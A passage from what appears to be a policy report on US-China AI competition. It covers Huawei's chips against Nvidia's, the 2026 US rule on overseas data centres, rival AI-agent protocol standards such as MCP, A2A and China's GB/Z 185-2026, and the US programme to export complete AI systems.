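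5. Check that the answers match those of the original, then look for whatever makes the new version slow.

A company that only wants to run a model can do this once and serve customers for months. Training is harder because the chips must also calculate corrections to billions of weights, thousands of chips must stay synchronized for weeks, and small numerical errors can build up until the run fails. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train the successor to its R1 model on Ascend chips with Huawei engineers on site, but went back to Nvidia for training and kept Huawei's chips for inference. Chinese officials made the same distinction between training and inference when they told companies what they could use H200s for.

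Still, training on Ascend chips is possible. In 2025 Huawei described how it had trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 of them. Because Huawei writes CANN, the chips' software, its engineers could fix faults that a customer would have had to report and wait for Huawei to fix. Leaving CUDA thus mostly takes time and skilled labour, which a large company can supply if it is under enough pressure.

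### How far Huawei is behind

On paper, one Huawei Ascend 910C does about 780 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit format common in training, against about 990 trillion for Nvidia's H200. It moves data to and from its memory about two-thirds as fast as the H200. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. In April 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis compared a Huawei system of 384 chips with an Nvidia system of 72 chips newer than the H200. The Huawei system had nearly twice the computing power but used about four times as much electricity.

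China can supply the electricity more easily than the chips. Most estimates of Huawei's output come from people with a stake in the answer:

- Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. He runs the controls, and a low number suggests that they work.
- Bloomberg reported in September 2025, from anonymous sources, that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of the 910C in 2026. A plan may assume factory output that does not materialise.
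- Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who had worked on export controls in the Biden White House, estimated that Huawei's chips would provide about 5 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, and about 2 per cent by 2027. He argued for keeping the controls.
- Nvidia's Jensen Huang has repeatedly called Huawei a formidable competitor. He was trying to persuade Washington to let him sell in China.

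Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the People's Daily in June 2025 that the company's chips were still a generation behind American ones. His admission is more persuasive than most praise or criticism of Huawei because he has an interest in selling the chips, although understating their quality might also have helped Huawei avoid further US sanctions.

These estimates are more than a year old, and Huawei planned to release a stronger series, the Ascend 950, during 2026, but they give a sense of scale. If Reuters' sources are right, the H200s in Hong Kong had more computing power on paper than all the 910Cs that Huawei planned to make in a year. Because the Chinese government holds the main competitor's products at the border, the dominance that James attributes to domestic chips in the Chinese market is a poor measure of their quality.

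### The November rule on data centres abroad

Chinese firms dominate the market for rented computing power in South-East Asia, according to *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026). Under the BIS opinions of 2009 and 2014 on remote computing, these firms could generally rent American chips there that they were not allowed to buy.

BIS closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Anyone in the world who ships the chips now needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies from China or other countries under US arms embargoes. These customers include subsidiaries abroad whose ultimate parent is in one of these countries. The rule controls the chips and does not declare remote computing to be an export. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim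 Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), it narrows the old exemption without entirely overturning it.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of trillion operations it can do in a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For the H200 that is about 990 times 16, or 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H200s, which is not many for a company that trains large models. A data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, could rent 500 H200s to a Chinese laboratory and stay below the limit. But if a second site rented the same laboratory another 500, and the two sites shared work as a single system, BIS would add them together and the total would exceed the limit.

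BIS also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. It says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Buyers with American headquarters are exempt from this part of the rule, provided the exporter meets reporting requirements.

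| Chips for | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| A Malaysian company's data centre in Johor with no Chinese customers | Generally no licence | Licence |
| An American company's data centre in Johor with no Chinese customers | Generally no licence | No licence, but a report |
| An American company's data centre in Johor that rents 1,000 H200s to a Chinese company | Generally no licence | Licence |
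| A German data centre that rents 1,000 H200s to a Chinese company | Generally no licence | Licence |
| A German data centre that rents 100 H200s to a Chinese company | Generally no licence | Generally no licence |

Data centres that already served Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", according to the rule's text as quoted by Morrison Foerster. BIS cannot easily recover chips already exported, but operators will need new ones within a few years. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals are open to challenge. The rule also formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on closed model weights.

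US-China rivalry plainly motivated the rule. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the rule's text, which refers to undermining the ability of companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models. BIS also chose the covered customers by nationality and a large volume of computing, criteria that would be poorly suited to stopping a small criminal group. The immediate background was a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese firms and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

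*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. The agency that companies abroad normally deal with may therefore not be the one that decides what happens next.

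Congress has been working to close the same gap. The Remote Access Security Act, which Representative Michael Lawler introduced in 2025 and the House passed in January, would let BIS act directly against a company that rents out computing power without a licence, even if the company never needs another American chip. A statute would also be harder for a later administration to undo. Lawmakers were also trying to add several export control measures to the annual defence bill, according to *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026).

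The rule could slow Chinese developers considerably. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to rented American chips, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times. The loss may be only partial, because BIS may grant some licences. Moonshot also has a reason to stress the harm to officials in Beijing, who could approve the import of chips that are already in Hong Kong.

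### Data centres, chip factories and rare earths

Malaysia has the most to lose among the five countries that BIS named. Mustaffa's *Sudden chill amid a boom* (2026) reports that it attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, and projects that count on Chinese demand are now at risk. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that six days later Malaysia advised operators not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies on a US blacklist, including Megaspeed.

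Malaysia's response suggests that pressure does not always drive countries away. Its data centres need American chips, and Chinese suppliers could not replace them in quantity while Chinese companies were themselves short of chips. American cloud companies also have an advantage over Malaysian ones, because the exemption for American buyers lets them fill a data centre in Johor without waiting for a licence. In the short term, the region will probably depend more on American suppliers and be less useful to Chinese customers. Chinese companies could still install Huawei's chips there later, if Huawei ever makes enough to export.

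For chip factories, the November rule concerns who designed the chip. Factories must presume that an advanced processor from an unapproved designer is a restricted data-centre chip, and BIS has narrowed the ways to prove otherwise. According to Garcia Herrero, TSMC and Samsung now need a licence to make chips designed in China or in the four South-East Asian countries. Beijing had been willing to keep using foreign factories, since MOFCOM's October draft promised automatic licences for manufacturing abroad, but Washington made that harder.

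Companies that sell chipmaking machines at first benefited from the restrictions. ASML, the Dutch maker of machines that print circuits on silicon, had sales in China of about 2.9 billion euros in 2022 and 10.2 billion in 2024, according to its annual reports. Chinese factories were buying the older machines they could still get. Part of the rise came from a backlog of earlier orders, which ASML could fill when other customers bought less. These sales may not last. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Beijing had been telling chipmakers to use Chinese equipment for at least half of new capacity.

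China's strongest means of retaliation is its control of rare earths, a group of 17 metals whose uses include powerful magnets. Chipmaking machines need these magnets for the motors that position silicon with extreme precision, and data centres need them in disk drives and fans. China refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths used in magnets, according to the International Energy Agency. Other countries also mine rare earths, but refineries take years to build.

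In April 2025 China's Ministry of Commerce began requiring licences to export seven rare earths. In October it said foreign companies would need its permission to export products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value. It would review uses in advanced chips case by case. The United States had long claimed similar power over foreign goods made with American technology. After Trump and Xi met on 30 October, China suspended the October rules for a year, and the United States suspended an expansion of its blacklist for the same period.

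Trump allowed the H200 sales about five weeks after that meeting, so China's leverage over rare earths may have helped loosen an American control. But Huang had been lobbying for the sales for months, and if Beijing had used its best bargaining tool to get H200s, it is unlikely to have left them in Hong Kong. The leverage probably did more to stop new American restrictions in late 2025 than to win access to this chip, and it did not prevent the data-centre rule a year later.

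### Whether the controls preserve the American lead

Supporters of the controls argue that computing power is what Chinese developers lack most. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. The tripled price of H200 servers and Moonshot's forecast also support this argument. Controls on chipmaking machines limit how many chips Huawei can have made, so Chinese companies cannot end the shortage just by spending more. Even a one-year delay would matter to people who expect AI to improve quickly in that time, especially if stronger models speed up research on the next ones.

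Huang and other critics answer that the controls drove Chinese customers to domestic chipmakers. In May 2025 he called the controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to 50 per cent in four years. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, but it is plausible. As long as Tencent could buy from Nvidia, it had little reason to rewrite kernels for CANN. Each new restriction made that work a better investment, and Chinese companies will still have the software if the restrictions end.

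China began pursuing self-sufficiency in chips before the 2022 US export controls. The government set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014, and Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in October 2018, before the United States blacklisted the company. The controls may still have changed how much private companies cooperated with the state's existing policy.

The H200 case does not settle whether American restrictions led China to pursue its own chips. Beijing kept imports of the chip low after Washington relaxed its ban, which suggests that China would have pursued its own chips anyway. But Beijing acted after more than three years of American restrictions, which may have convinced it that no American permission would last. That distrust would also explain the low imports.

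Comparing AI chips with products that Washington never restricted would help show how much US export controls have shifted Chinese buyers to domestic suppliers. If Chinese suppliers gained customers just as quickly in, say, office software or ordinary industrial chips, China's general policy of self-reliance explains most of the change. If they gained customers much faster in AI chips, and mainly after each new control, the controls probably mattered. Orders from private companies would be more informative than those from state-owned companies, which have to follow government policy regardless of what Nvidia is allowed to sell.

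Prices on the unofficial market are another way to test whether Huawei is catching up. If it is, buyers should pay a smaller premium for Nvidia's chips even when few are available. As of October 2026 the premium was growing, so Nvidia's chips are still hard to replace, although growing demand for AI would also push up the price.

The November rule may provide the clearest evidence, because it suddenly restricts the rental of American chips, which some Chinese developers used much more than others. If the controls protect the American lead, in 2027 the developers that relied most on rented chips should fall behind both American laboratories and Chinese competitors with their own hardware. If the critics are right, those developers should move their training to Ascend chips, and Huawei's output should rise faster than it had planned. The controls could also lengthen the American lead for a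 year or two and then leave China with a stronger supplier. Their value would then depend on how much the extra time was worth.

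## Rival technical standards for AI agents

The United States and China both now have rules for how AI agents connect to other programs. Anthropic and Google published the best-known ones in 2024 and 2025, and China announced a national series in June 2026. If American and Chinese agents followed different rules, companies that switched between them could have to rewrite software, as they do when they move from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. Unlike chips and closed models, these rules are public documents, so a government can hardly keep them from anyone.

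### What an agent has to do

Suppose a furniture maker in Surabaya tells its AI agent to ship 200 chairs to a shop in Hamburg by 1 March. The agent first has to look up the chairs' size and weight in the company's stock database, which it treats as an outside tool. It then has to find a freight company whose agent takes bookings from Surabaya. Before they do business, each agent needs proof of whom the other represents, and the freight company needs to know whether the furniture maker's agent is authorized to sign a contract. The two agents then exchange messages, perhaps for days, about prices, dates and customs papers. Finally, the furniture maker's agent calls another tool, at a bank, to pay.

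Connecting 30 furniture makers with 20 freight companies takes 600 connections if programmers write a separate one for each pair. If every company follows one protocol, a shared set of rules for exchanging messages, each writes a single interface, for a total of 50. If there are two rival protocols and every company supports both, the total is 100. Rival protocols therefore waste money, but companies can still connect with each other unless something stops a company from supporting both.

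### MCP and A2A

Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect AI models with tools. A tool's owner runs a small program, called an MCP server, that gives the agent a list of the tool's functions and the information each one needs. A furniture maker's stock database, for example, might offer a function that takes a product number and returns a weight. The model picks a function from the list, the application sends the request, and the server returns the answer.

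Google followed in April 2025 with Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to each other. The freight company publishes an "agent card", a short file that lists its agent's skills, internet address and login methods. The furniture maker's agent reads the card and opens a task, and the two agents exchange messages until the freight agent marks the task as complete. Neither company has to reveal which model its agent runs on.

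Both protocols now belong to the Linux Foundation, an American non-profit organisation that hosts open-source projects. 21CTO's *What Is the New Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol* lists Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Google, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow as the companies behind the A2A project. In December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body within the Linux Foundation that Anthropic had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Huawei and Lenovo have since joined the Agentic AI Foundation, Huawei as a gold member, according to Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. MCP's maintainers still decide its technical direction, and membership does not give Huawei that power.

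No neutral organisation counts how many agents use either protocol. When Anthropic gave MCP away, it said there were more than 10,000 active public MCP servers. The Australian Government Architecture, which sets technical rules for Australian public bodies, calls MCP "widely adopted". In a proposal for new internet standards, Sarker and colleagues (2026) describe both protocols as "broadly adopted" and complementary. An earlier version of that proposal, *AI Agent Interoperable Protocol Framework (AIPF)* (2026), lists engineers from China Mobile and Alibaba Cloud among its contributors.

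Chinese companies took up MCP early. In April 2025 Alibaba's cloud business added it to its platform for building AI applications, and Alipay released an MCP server for payments. The Chinese open-source project openJiuwen's *agent-protocol* gives programmers ready-made software for both MCP and A2A. *从“智能互联”迈向“智能互协”* (程子学 and 王晨, 2025) describes the two protocols together as a key foundation of a future internet of agents, but as poorly suited to work that involves many people and agents at once. By the time China had a national series of its own, some of its largest technology companies were already using the American protocols.

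### The American government's part

The US government has left companies to write the protocols. CAISI, the Commerce Department's model-testing office, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes plans to help industry develop standards, help Americans lead in international standards bodies, support open-source protocols, and study the security and identity of agents.

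The initiative began with consultations. CAISI requested information on agent security, with responses due by 9 March. Another laboratory at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on how agents should identify themselves and prove what they are authorized to do, with comments due by 2 April. CAISI also planned meetings, starting in April, on barriers to AI adoption in particular industries. NIST promised guidelines and research later but did not announce its own protocol.

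The initiative's stated aims are partly competitive and include "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". But NIST's main practical worry is that customers will not trust or buy agents that cannot work together. NIST would have this worry even if there were no Chinese competitors, and nothing in the plan excludes Chinese companies from the protocols.

### China's seven documents

On 26 June 2026 Chinese officials presented GB/Z 185-2026, a series of seven documents on how AI agents connect. The series introduces what officials call the Agent Interconnection Protocol (AIP). *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) cites a state television report that companies will be able to plug in standard components, which should cut development costs and bring products to market sooner.

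The documents are guidance that companies do not have to follow. In China's system, the code GB marks a compulsory national standard, GB/T a recommended one, and GB/Z a guiding technical document, usually for technology that is still changing. *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*, from SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, explains that officials publish guidance early to build agreement quickly and set limits before an industry has settled on its own practices.

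The Chinese design differs most from the American protocols in how it handles identity. Under the procedure described in the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the "Era of Collaboration"!* (2026), the furniture maker would register its agent with an identity service provider, which would check the agent, open an account, allocate a unique code and issue digital credentials. The freight company would do the same and also file a description of what its agent can do. A discovery service would then match the furniture maker's request with that description. The two agents would have to verify each other's identity before exchanging messages about the shipment.

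| Task | MCP and A2A | GB/Z 185-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prove identity | Each company chooses its own login system | Unique code and credentials from a registration provider (parts 2 and 3) |
| Describe and find agents | Agent cards, which companies publish themselves | Registered descriptions and a discovery service (parts 4 and 5) |
| Exchange messages | A2A | Direct, group or mixed exchanges (part 6) |
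| Call tools | MCP | Own procedure and data formats (part 7) |

Part 1 of the series sets out the overall architecture. By July, providers had issued about 2,000 identity codes, the first under the system, to agents in important industries, according to CCTV News. That is a small trial given the size of China's software industry.

Officials gave domestic reasons for the series. Zhu Meina of the market regulator complains in *智能体互联告别“信息孤岛” 市场监管总局发布7项国标* (Securities Times, 证券时报) of incompatible interfaces, the lack of an identity management system, and agents from different suppliers that cannot work together. The series is part of a plan for 146 national AI standards, which the Chinese business outlet Yicai says covers subjects from robots to the use of AI in steelmaking. This breadth makes the plan look more like ordinary industrial policy than a response to one foreign protocol.

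### Whether the two sets of rules can work together

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology mentions MCP and A2A only to say that no consensus has formed around them and that they do not fully meet the industry's needs. It does not say whether agents built for these protocols can also follow the Chinese documents. The complaint has some technical basis, as Sarker and colleagues find that the two protocols lack ways to discover agents across different networks and to prove cryptographically who has authorised an agent to act for whom.

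Two Chinese proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops most of the internet's basic protocols, suggest that the systems could be combined. *Agent Collaboration Protocols Architecture for Internet of Agents* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among five "domains" almost identical to those in the national series. Its identity code can include the registration centre, the company behind the agent, serial numbers and a check code. The proposal specifies what information must pass between the parts of the system but does not require a particular protocol to carry it.

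*Multi-agent Collaboration Protocol Suite* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes from researchers at China Telecom, the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, a Beijing research laboratory and the software company AsiaInfo. Its diagram shows agents communicating through A2A, and it allows MCP for calling tools. It adds a layer of "agent gateways", servers that register agents, issue identity codes and forward requests. If a gateway in Surabaya has no record of a freight agent, it forwards the furniture maker's request to another gateway, and so on until one finds a match. The two agents then communicate directly.

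In these proposals, Chinese engineers have designed identity codes to work alongside the American protocols. The national documents may still be incompatible in detail, especially part 7, which has its own data formats for calling tools. Even if the formats differ, a programmer can fairly easily write a translator that turns an MCP request for a chair's weight into the Chinese equivalent, because both contain a function's name and a product number.

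But a translator cannot supply an officially registered identity. According to SESEC, the standards authority intends to make the identity code documents compulsory after testing them in pilot projects. SESEC warns that every agent operating in China may then need a Chinese code. The Hamburg shop's agent could fully support AIP and still be unable to order from a factory in Guangdong until a registration provider had accepted it. Providers can also suspend or revoke codes. If codes become compulsory, the authorities would be able to control foreign agents' access, although nobody has yet published rules on which foreigners could register.

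China tried something similar with Wi-Fi. In 2003 it announced that wireless equipment sold in the country would have to use a Chinese security protocol called WAPI. It postponed the requirement in 2004 after American objections, and in 2006 the members of ISO rejected WAPI as an international standard. Chinese regulators later approved phones with Wi-Fi if they also supported WAPI. Apple and other manufacturers added it, so the same phone could connect in China and abroad. A compulsory identity code might lead to a similar result, with foreign agents carrying a Chinese code in addition to their usual login. The main difference is that a phone maker needed approval only once for each model, while an agent would depend on a code that someone could later revoke.

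### From a national proposal to an international standard

SESEC thinks it highly likely that China will develop its agent protocols at home and then propose them to ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). Beijing's potential gain depends on which body it approaches, because the three bodies give governments very different amounts of power.

Each country has one member in ISO and IEC. China's is the Standardization Administration, according to Zhu's paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs. A country that wants a new standard must persuade a committee's members to take it on, and several of them must supply experts to revise the text. Before publication, two-thirds of the committee's voting members must approve the draft, and no more than a quarter of all votes may go against it. The process often takes 18 months to three years, according to *What Washington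 Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards* (Sheehan and Feldgoise, 2023).

The ITU is a United Nations agency whose members are governments, though companies can also join and submit proposals. Sheehan and Feldgoise report complaints that its weak procedures let geopolitics influence decisions. Many companies have responded by ignoring its standards.

People take part in the IETF as individuals, not as representatives of countries, and anyone can submit a draft. A draft has no official standing and expires after six months unless someone renews it. To turn it into a standard, its supporters normally need a working group, and the group must reach "rough consensus", which its chairs judge from discussion, not by counting votes.

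The Chinese gateway proposal, DMSC (Dynamic Multi-agent Secured Collaboration), went through the early part of this process in 2026. Its supporters presented it in March at an IETF meeting in Shenzhen. The Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)* describes that session as an attempt to coordinate competing work on agents. Wang (2026), in *DMSC (Dynamic Multi-agent Secured Collaboration)*, named experts from Huawei, Alibaba, ZTE, China Telecom and several Chinese universities as backers, along with IBM. Telecoms companies have a commercial reason to support gateways because they could earn money running them.

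IETF's *Dynamic Multi-agent Secured Collaboration (DMSC)* records that the supporters first asked for a working group. By July they had only a discussion session, which could not create a working group. The IETF agenda for the session set "guardrails" against overlap with A2A, MCP and other projects, and included the question of where a gateway was necessary and where it was merely convenient. Forkast, a news site, reports that the session ended in a "quiet exit".

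A broader proposal, agentproto, did better at the same meeting. Its organisers planned to coordinate with existing protocol projects through people who take part in both, according to their IETF session request. Forkast gives the result as 154 to 51 in favour of a working group, but 124 to 38 against the organisers' proposed scope. IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* confirm both outcomes and record that the chairs took the question of scope back to the mailing list, so the meeting did not create the group.

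The DMSC session showed that support from many Chinese companies was not enough to get a design through the IETF when other engineers doubted the need for it. The session was not a defeat for China, however, because IBM supported DMSC, Chinese engineers also contribute to rival drafts, and participants were just as sceptical of agentproto's scope.

### What China's diplomacy adds

Chinese diplomats can promote technical rules without persuading a committee of engineers. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes a series of plans for global AI governance that Beijing has issued since 2023, a cooperation centre with the BRICS group of emerging economies, and a September 2025 agreement with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) on AI safety and adoption. China has announced joint AI standards with Laos and Cambodia and is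 translating its technical standards for use in the region. The agent series is part of this effort. According to CCTV News, an English version appeared at the World AI Conference in July, Russian and Arabic versions will follow, and China plans to promote the series in ASEAN.

A translation does not oblige anyone to use a standard. Wong and Fedasiuk think the stronger influence comes from selling rules together with equipment. A ministry that buys Chinese data centres, takes advice from Chinese consultants and runs Chinese models may adopt Chinese rules because that is easiest. American companies would then have to build a special version for that country, leave its market or accept rules they dislike. This could happen with agents if a government buys a Chinese customs system that accepts only agents with Chinese identity codes. The Surabaya furniture maker would then need such a code to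 export its chairs, whatever protocol its freight company preferred.

Diplomacy could also help Beijing at home, because World Trade Organization rules favour international standards over national ones. Sheehan and Feldgoise warn that China can push a domestic standard through the ITU and then require it at home as an "international" one, which disadvantages foreign companies. If the ITU adopted China's identity code and China made it compulsory, the United States or the European Union would find it much harder to challenge the requirement as a trade barrier, even if no other country used the code.

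### How well "standards war" describes the contest

In 2023, Sheehan and Feldgoise challenged the fear of many in Washington that China is taking over international standards bodies and using them to dominate technology. They examined 15 submissions from American industry groups and other private organisations to a government inquiry. Only one described a case of undue Chinese influence, and two more mentioned that the concern existed. In 2021, China ranked sixth in the number of ISO committee secretariats it held, with 69, slightly fewer than in 2016. Participants told Sheehan and Feldgoise that most Chinese delegates followed the rules, and Kerry later found much the same in AI standards.

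They explained that anyone trying to force a bad standard on the world must first get other experts to agree to it and then get companies to use it, though companies are free to ignore it. They acknowledged real abuses. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese participants at two telecoms meetings were told to vote for Huawei's proposal. Chinese subsidies for each submission also encouraged many weak proposals. But they thought excluding China or withdrawing American money would do more harm than these abuses did.

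Sheehan and Feldgoise admitted that their sample was small and that companies may have kept quiet for fear of losing business in China. Chinese activity has also grown. Wong and Fedasiuk cite official figures of 505 Chinese proposals to ISO and IEC in 2025, and 285 international standards that Chinese organisations tried to lead. They concede that experts disagree about how much of this reflects technical strength and how much reflects a wish to increase the totals. The figures count Chinese submissions, so they cannot show that other countries accepted bad standards.

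The events of 2026 mostly support the 2023 critique on agents, because they do not resemble a split between two hostile camps with incompatible systems. Huawei joined the American-led body for agent protocols, Chinese engineers wrote A2A and MCP into their own proposal, and the IETF did not adopt the gateway design.

The critique applies less well to compulsory national rules, which companies cannot ignore. Sheehan and Feldgoise noted that China sometimes writes standards into its regulations. They found few documented cases, apart from some railways, of Chinese companies using standards to lock in foreign countries. But an identity code for agents would be easier to require than a railway gauge and cheaper to introduce. The contest over agents is therefore more likely to depend on who may register in each market than on whose message format is voted through at standards bodies in Geneva.

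### What model restrictions had to do with it

China began work on its agent series before the US order of 12 June 2026, so the order did not cause it. In July 2025, a state standards institute and more than 80 companies, universities and other organisations launched a joint initiative on agent protocols at the World AI Conference. Pilot projects followed in December. PlusStd's catalogue entry *GB/Z 185.2-2026* (2026) dates the identity code document to 22 May. *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* (Science and Technology Daily [科技日报], 2026) reported on 9 June that the authorities had already approved the documents, though it gave their number as eight and officials later presented seven.

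The launch also came before Anthropic banned Chinese-owned companies in September 2025, but after OpenAI's 2024 block and the American chip controls, which may have made Chinese officials more anxious to avoid foreign technology in general. On 8 May 2026, three Chinese agencies issued a policy on agents that calls for work with domestic operating systems and for stronger supply chain security. Geopolitechs interprets this as a wish not to depend on foreign technology, though the policy also calls for Chinese participation in international standards. Incompatible products and a fast-growing market would probably have led to a national series of standards even without American restrictions, as they led to MCP and A2A in the United States.

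Export controls have disrupted standards work before. After Washington blacklisted Huawei in 2019, some American companies withdrew from technical discussions that included it, fearing that explaining a proposal might count as an illegal export. BIS changed its rules in June 2020 to let them return. China's October 2026 draft likewise eases exports for standard-setting. Both governments have thus tried to keep their export controls from reducing their own influence over standards.

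Restrictions on models also give customers little reason to abandon MCP. Anthropic could not switch off the protocol when it switched off Fable 5, so customers could use the MCP servers they had built for that model with other companies' models. The insurance company that would have to spend 120,000 dollars rewriting forty programs could avoid much of that cost if the programs were MCP servers and its new supplier supported MCP. MCP, though American in origin, therefore makes it cheaper to switch from an American model to another, including a Chinese one.

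Chinese companies could lose their say over future versions of MCP because the Linux Foundation, which hosts the protocol, has to obey US sanctions. In October 2024, those sanctions led the maintainers of the Linux kernel to remove about a dozen Russian developers from their list. Chinese companies could still use and change the published version of MCP, but the risk of losing influence over later ones gives Beijing a reason to keep its own series of standards in reserve while Chinese companies build on the American protocols.

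## The US programme to export complete AI systems

The US government has left companies to write the rules for how AI agents connect, but it is directly involved in selling American AI abroad. In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, President Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a matter of national security. PYMNTS's *President Trump's AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech* reports that the administration was willing to sell the whole AI stack, including technical standards, to countries that joined "America's AI Alliance". Turning them away would be an "unforced error" that sent them to America's rivals. The plan also aimed to keep the technology from those rivals, for instance by using features in advanced chips that verify the chips' location.

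In the same month, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (White House, 2025), which aims for worldwide adoption of American "technologies, standards, and governance models". The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, saw a marked change from the Biden administration, which had relied heavily on controlling chips. Biden's Diffusion Rule would also have spread American standards, so the two presidents differed less in their aims than in their methods.

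Selling complete AI systems makes it harder for buyers to switch suppliers. A country that buys only American chips can run Chinese models on them, but one that also builds its public services on American cloud software and applications would have much more to replace if it switched. Complete systems also suit governments with few engineers of their own. Chinese companies also sell AI products in bundles. By December 2025, Alibaba and Huawei were marketing "AI in a box", which combined Huawei chips, Alibaba cloud services and ready-trained models, according to CNAS's *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025).

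### What goes into a package

The Commerce Department announced a call for proposals on 16 March 2026 and accepted them from 1 April to 30 June. Under the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), a consortium of companies proposes a package that covers five layers. The consortium must name the countries or regions where it hopes to sell, but it does not need a buyer.

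A consortium selling a system for hospitals in Indonesia, for example, would need chips and cloud services, software that prepares and labels patient records, a model, protection against hackers, and an application, such as one that drafts discharge letters. The largest supplier in each of these layers must belong to the consortium, and an American company with experience abroad must lead it.

| Layer | Required American share | Suppliers from China and other "countries of concern" |
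|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers, networks and cloud | 51 per cent of the hardware's value, with exceptions | Barred as partners; consortium must disclose any of their products |
| Data preparation and labelling | None | Barred |
| Models | Owner at least 51 per cent American, with exceptions | Barred, including their open-weight models |
| Security | None | Barred |
| Applications | None | Barred |

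The hardware test could be hard to pass, because it counts value from manufacturing in the United States and TSMC makes most of Nvidia's advanced chips in Taiwan. But a package that fails the test is not automatically excluded. The department also allows foreign "National Champion Enterprises" to supply the model or most of the hardware, but only for their own country. A French developer's closed model could therefore go into a package for France but not one for Morocco.

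Foreign open-weight models can also be eligible without an American owner if an American company adapts, secures and supports them. This exception does not cover models from Chinese developers, so a consortium could not offer Kimi K3 even if an American company had retrained it and ran it on American servers.

A consortium also may not use a subcontractor or local partner that has a Chinese majority owner. The law firm Simpson Thacher, in *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026), concludes that the department designed the call to move American companies and their partners away from Chinese AI. It says the long-term effects may reach even companies that never join a consortium. For example, an Indonesian software firm that installs systems for hospitals might refuse a Chinese investor so that American companies could still hire it. The programme can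 encourage platform decoupling in this way without forbidding the Indonesian government to buy anything from China.

### What the government offers, and to whom

The department puts approved packages on a "menu" that American diplomats show to foreign governments and companies. It may also introduce the sellers to officials, give priority to their export licence applications and refer them to federal lenders. The International Trade Administration does not guarantee any of this help, or that the sellers will get a licence or loan.

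The call sets conditions for sellers but leaves buyers fairly free to take one layer of a package and decline the rest. Buyers' main obligations would come later, through the contract and any export licence, which may limit who can use the chips. Standards reach buyers less visibly, through the department's preference for packages whose security follows American guidelines, such as the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, or something comparable. A hospital that trains its staff and writes its procedures around those guidelines has slightly more reason to choose American products next time.

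Consortia submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The Commerce Department named the first 33 successful applications on 16 November. The original timetable had implied decisions by late September for proposals that were complete when submitted. Before the announcement, the department had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, after "Super Intelligence", the administration's new term for AI.

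*Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes one of the packages, in which the business software company Salesforce offers its own cloud system, data management from Informatica, and AI agents that run on Salesforce's models or other companies'. Salesforce says it already supports government work in more than 30 countries, so at least some of its foreign sales did not depend on the programme.

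The department approves packages, not countries, so the 33 approvals do not mean that any sale has taken place. A second phase opened for applications on 30 November. It lets companies seek support for a single deal without offering all five layers, which should make it easier to tell whether the programme wins customers.

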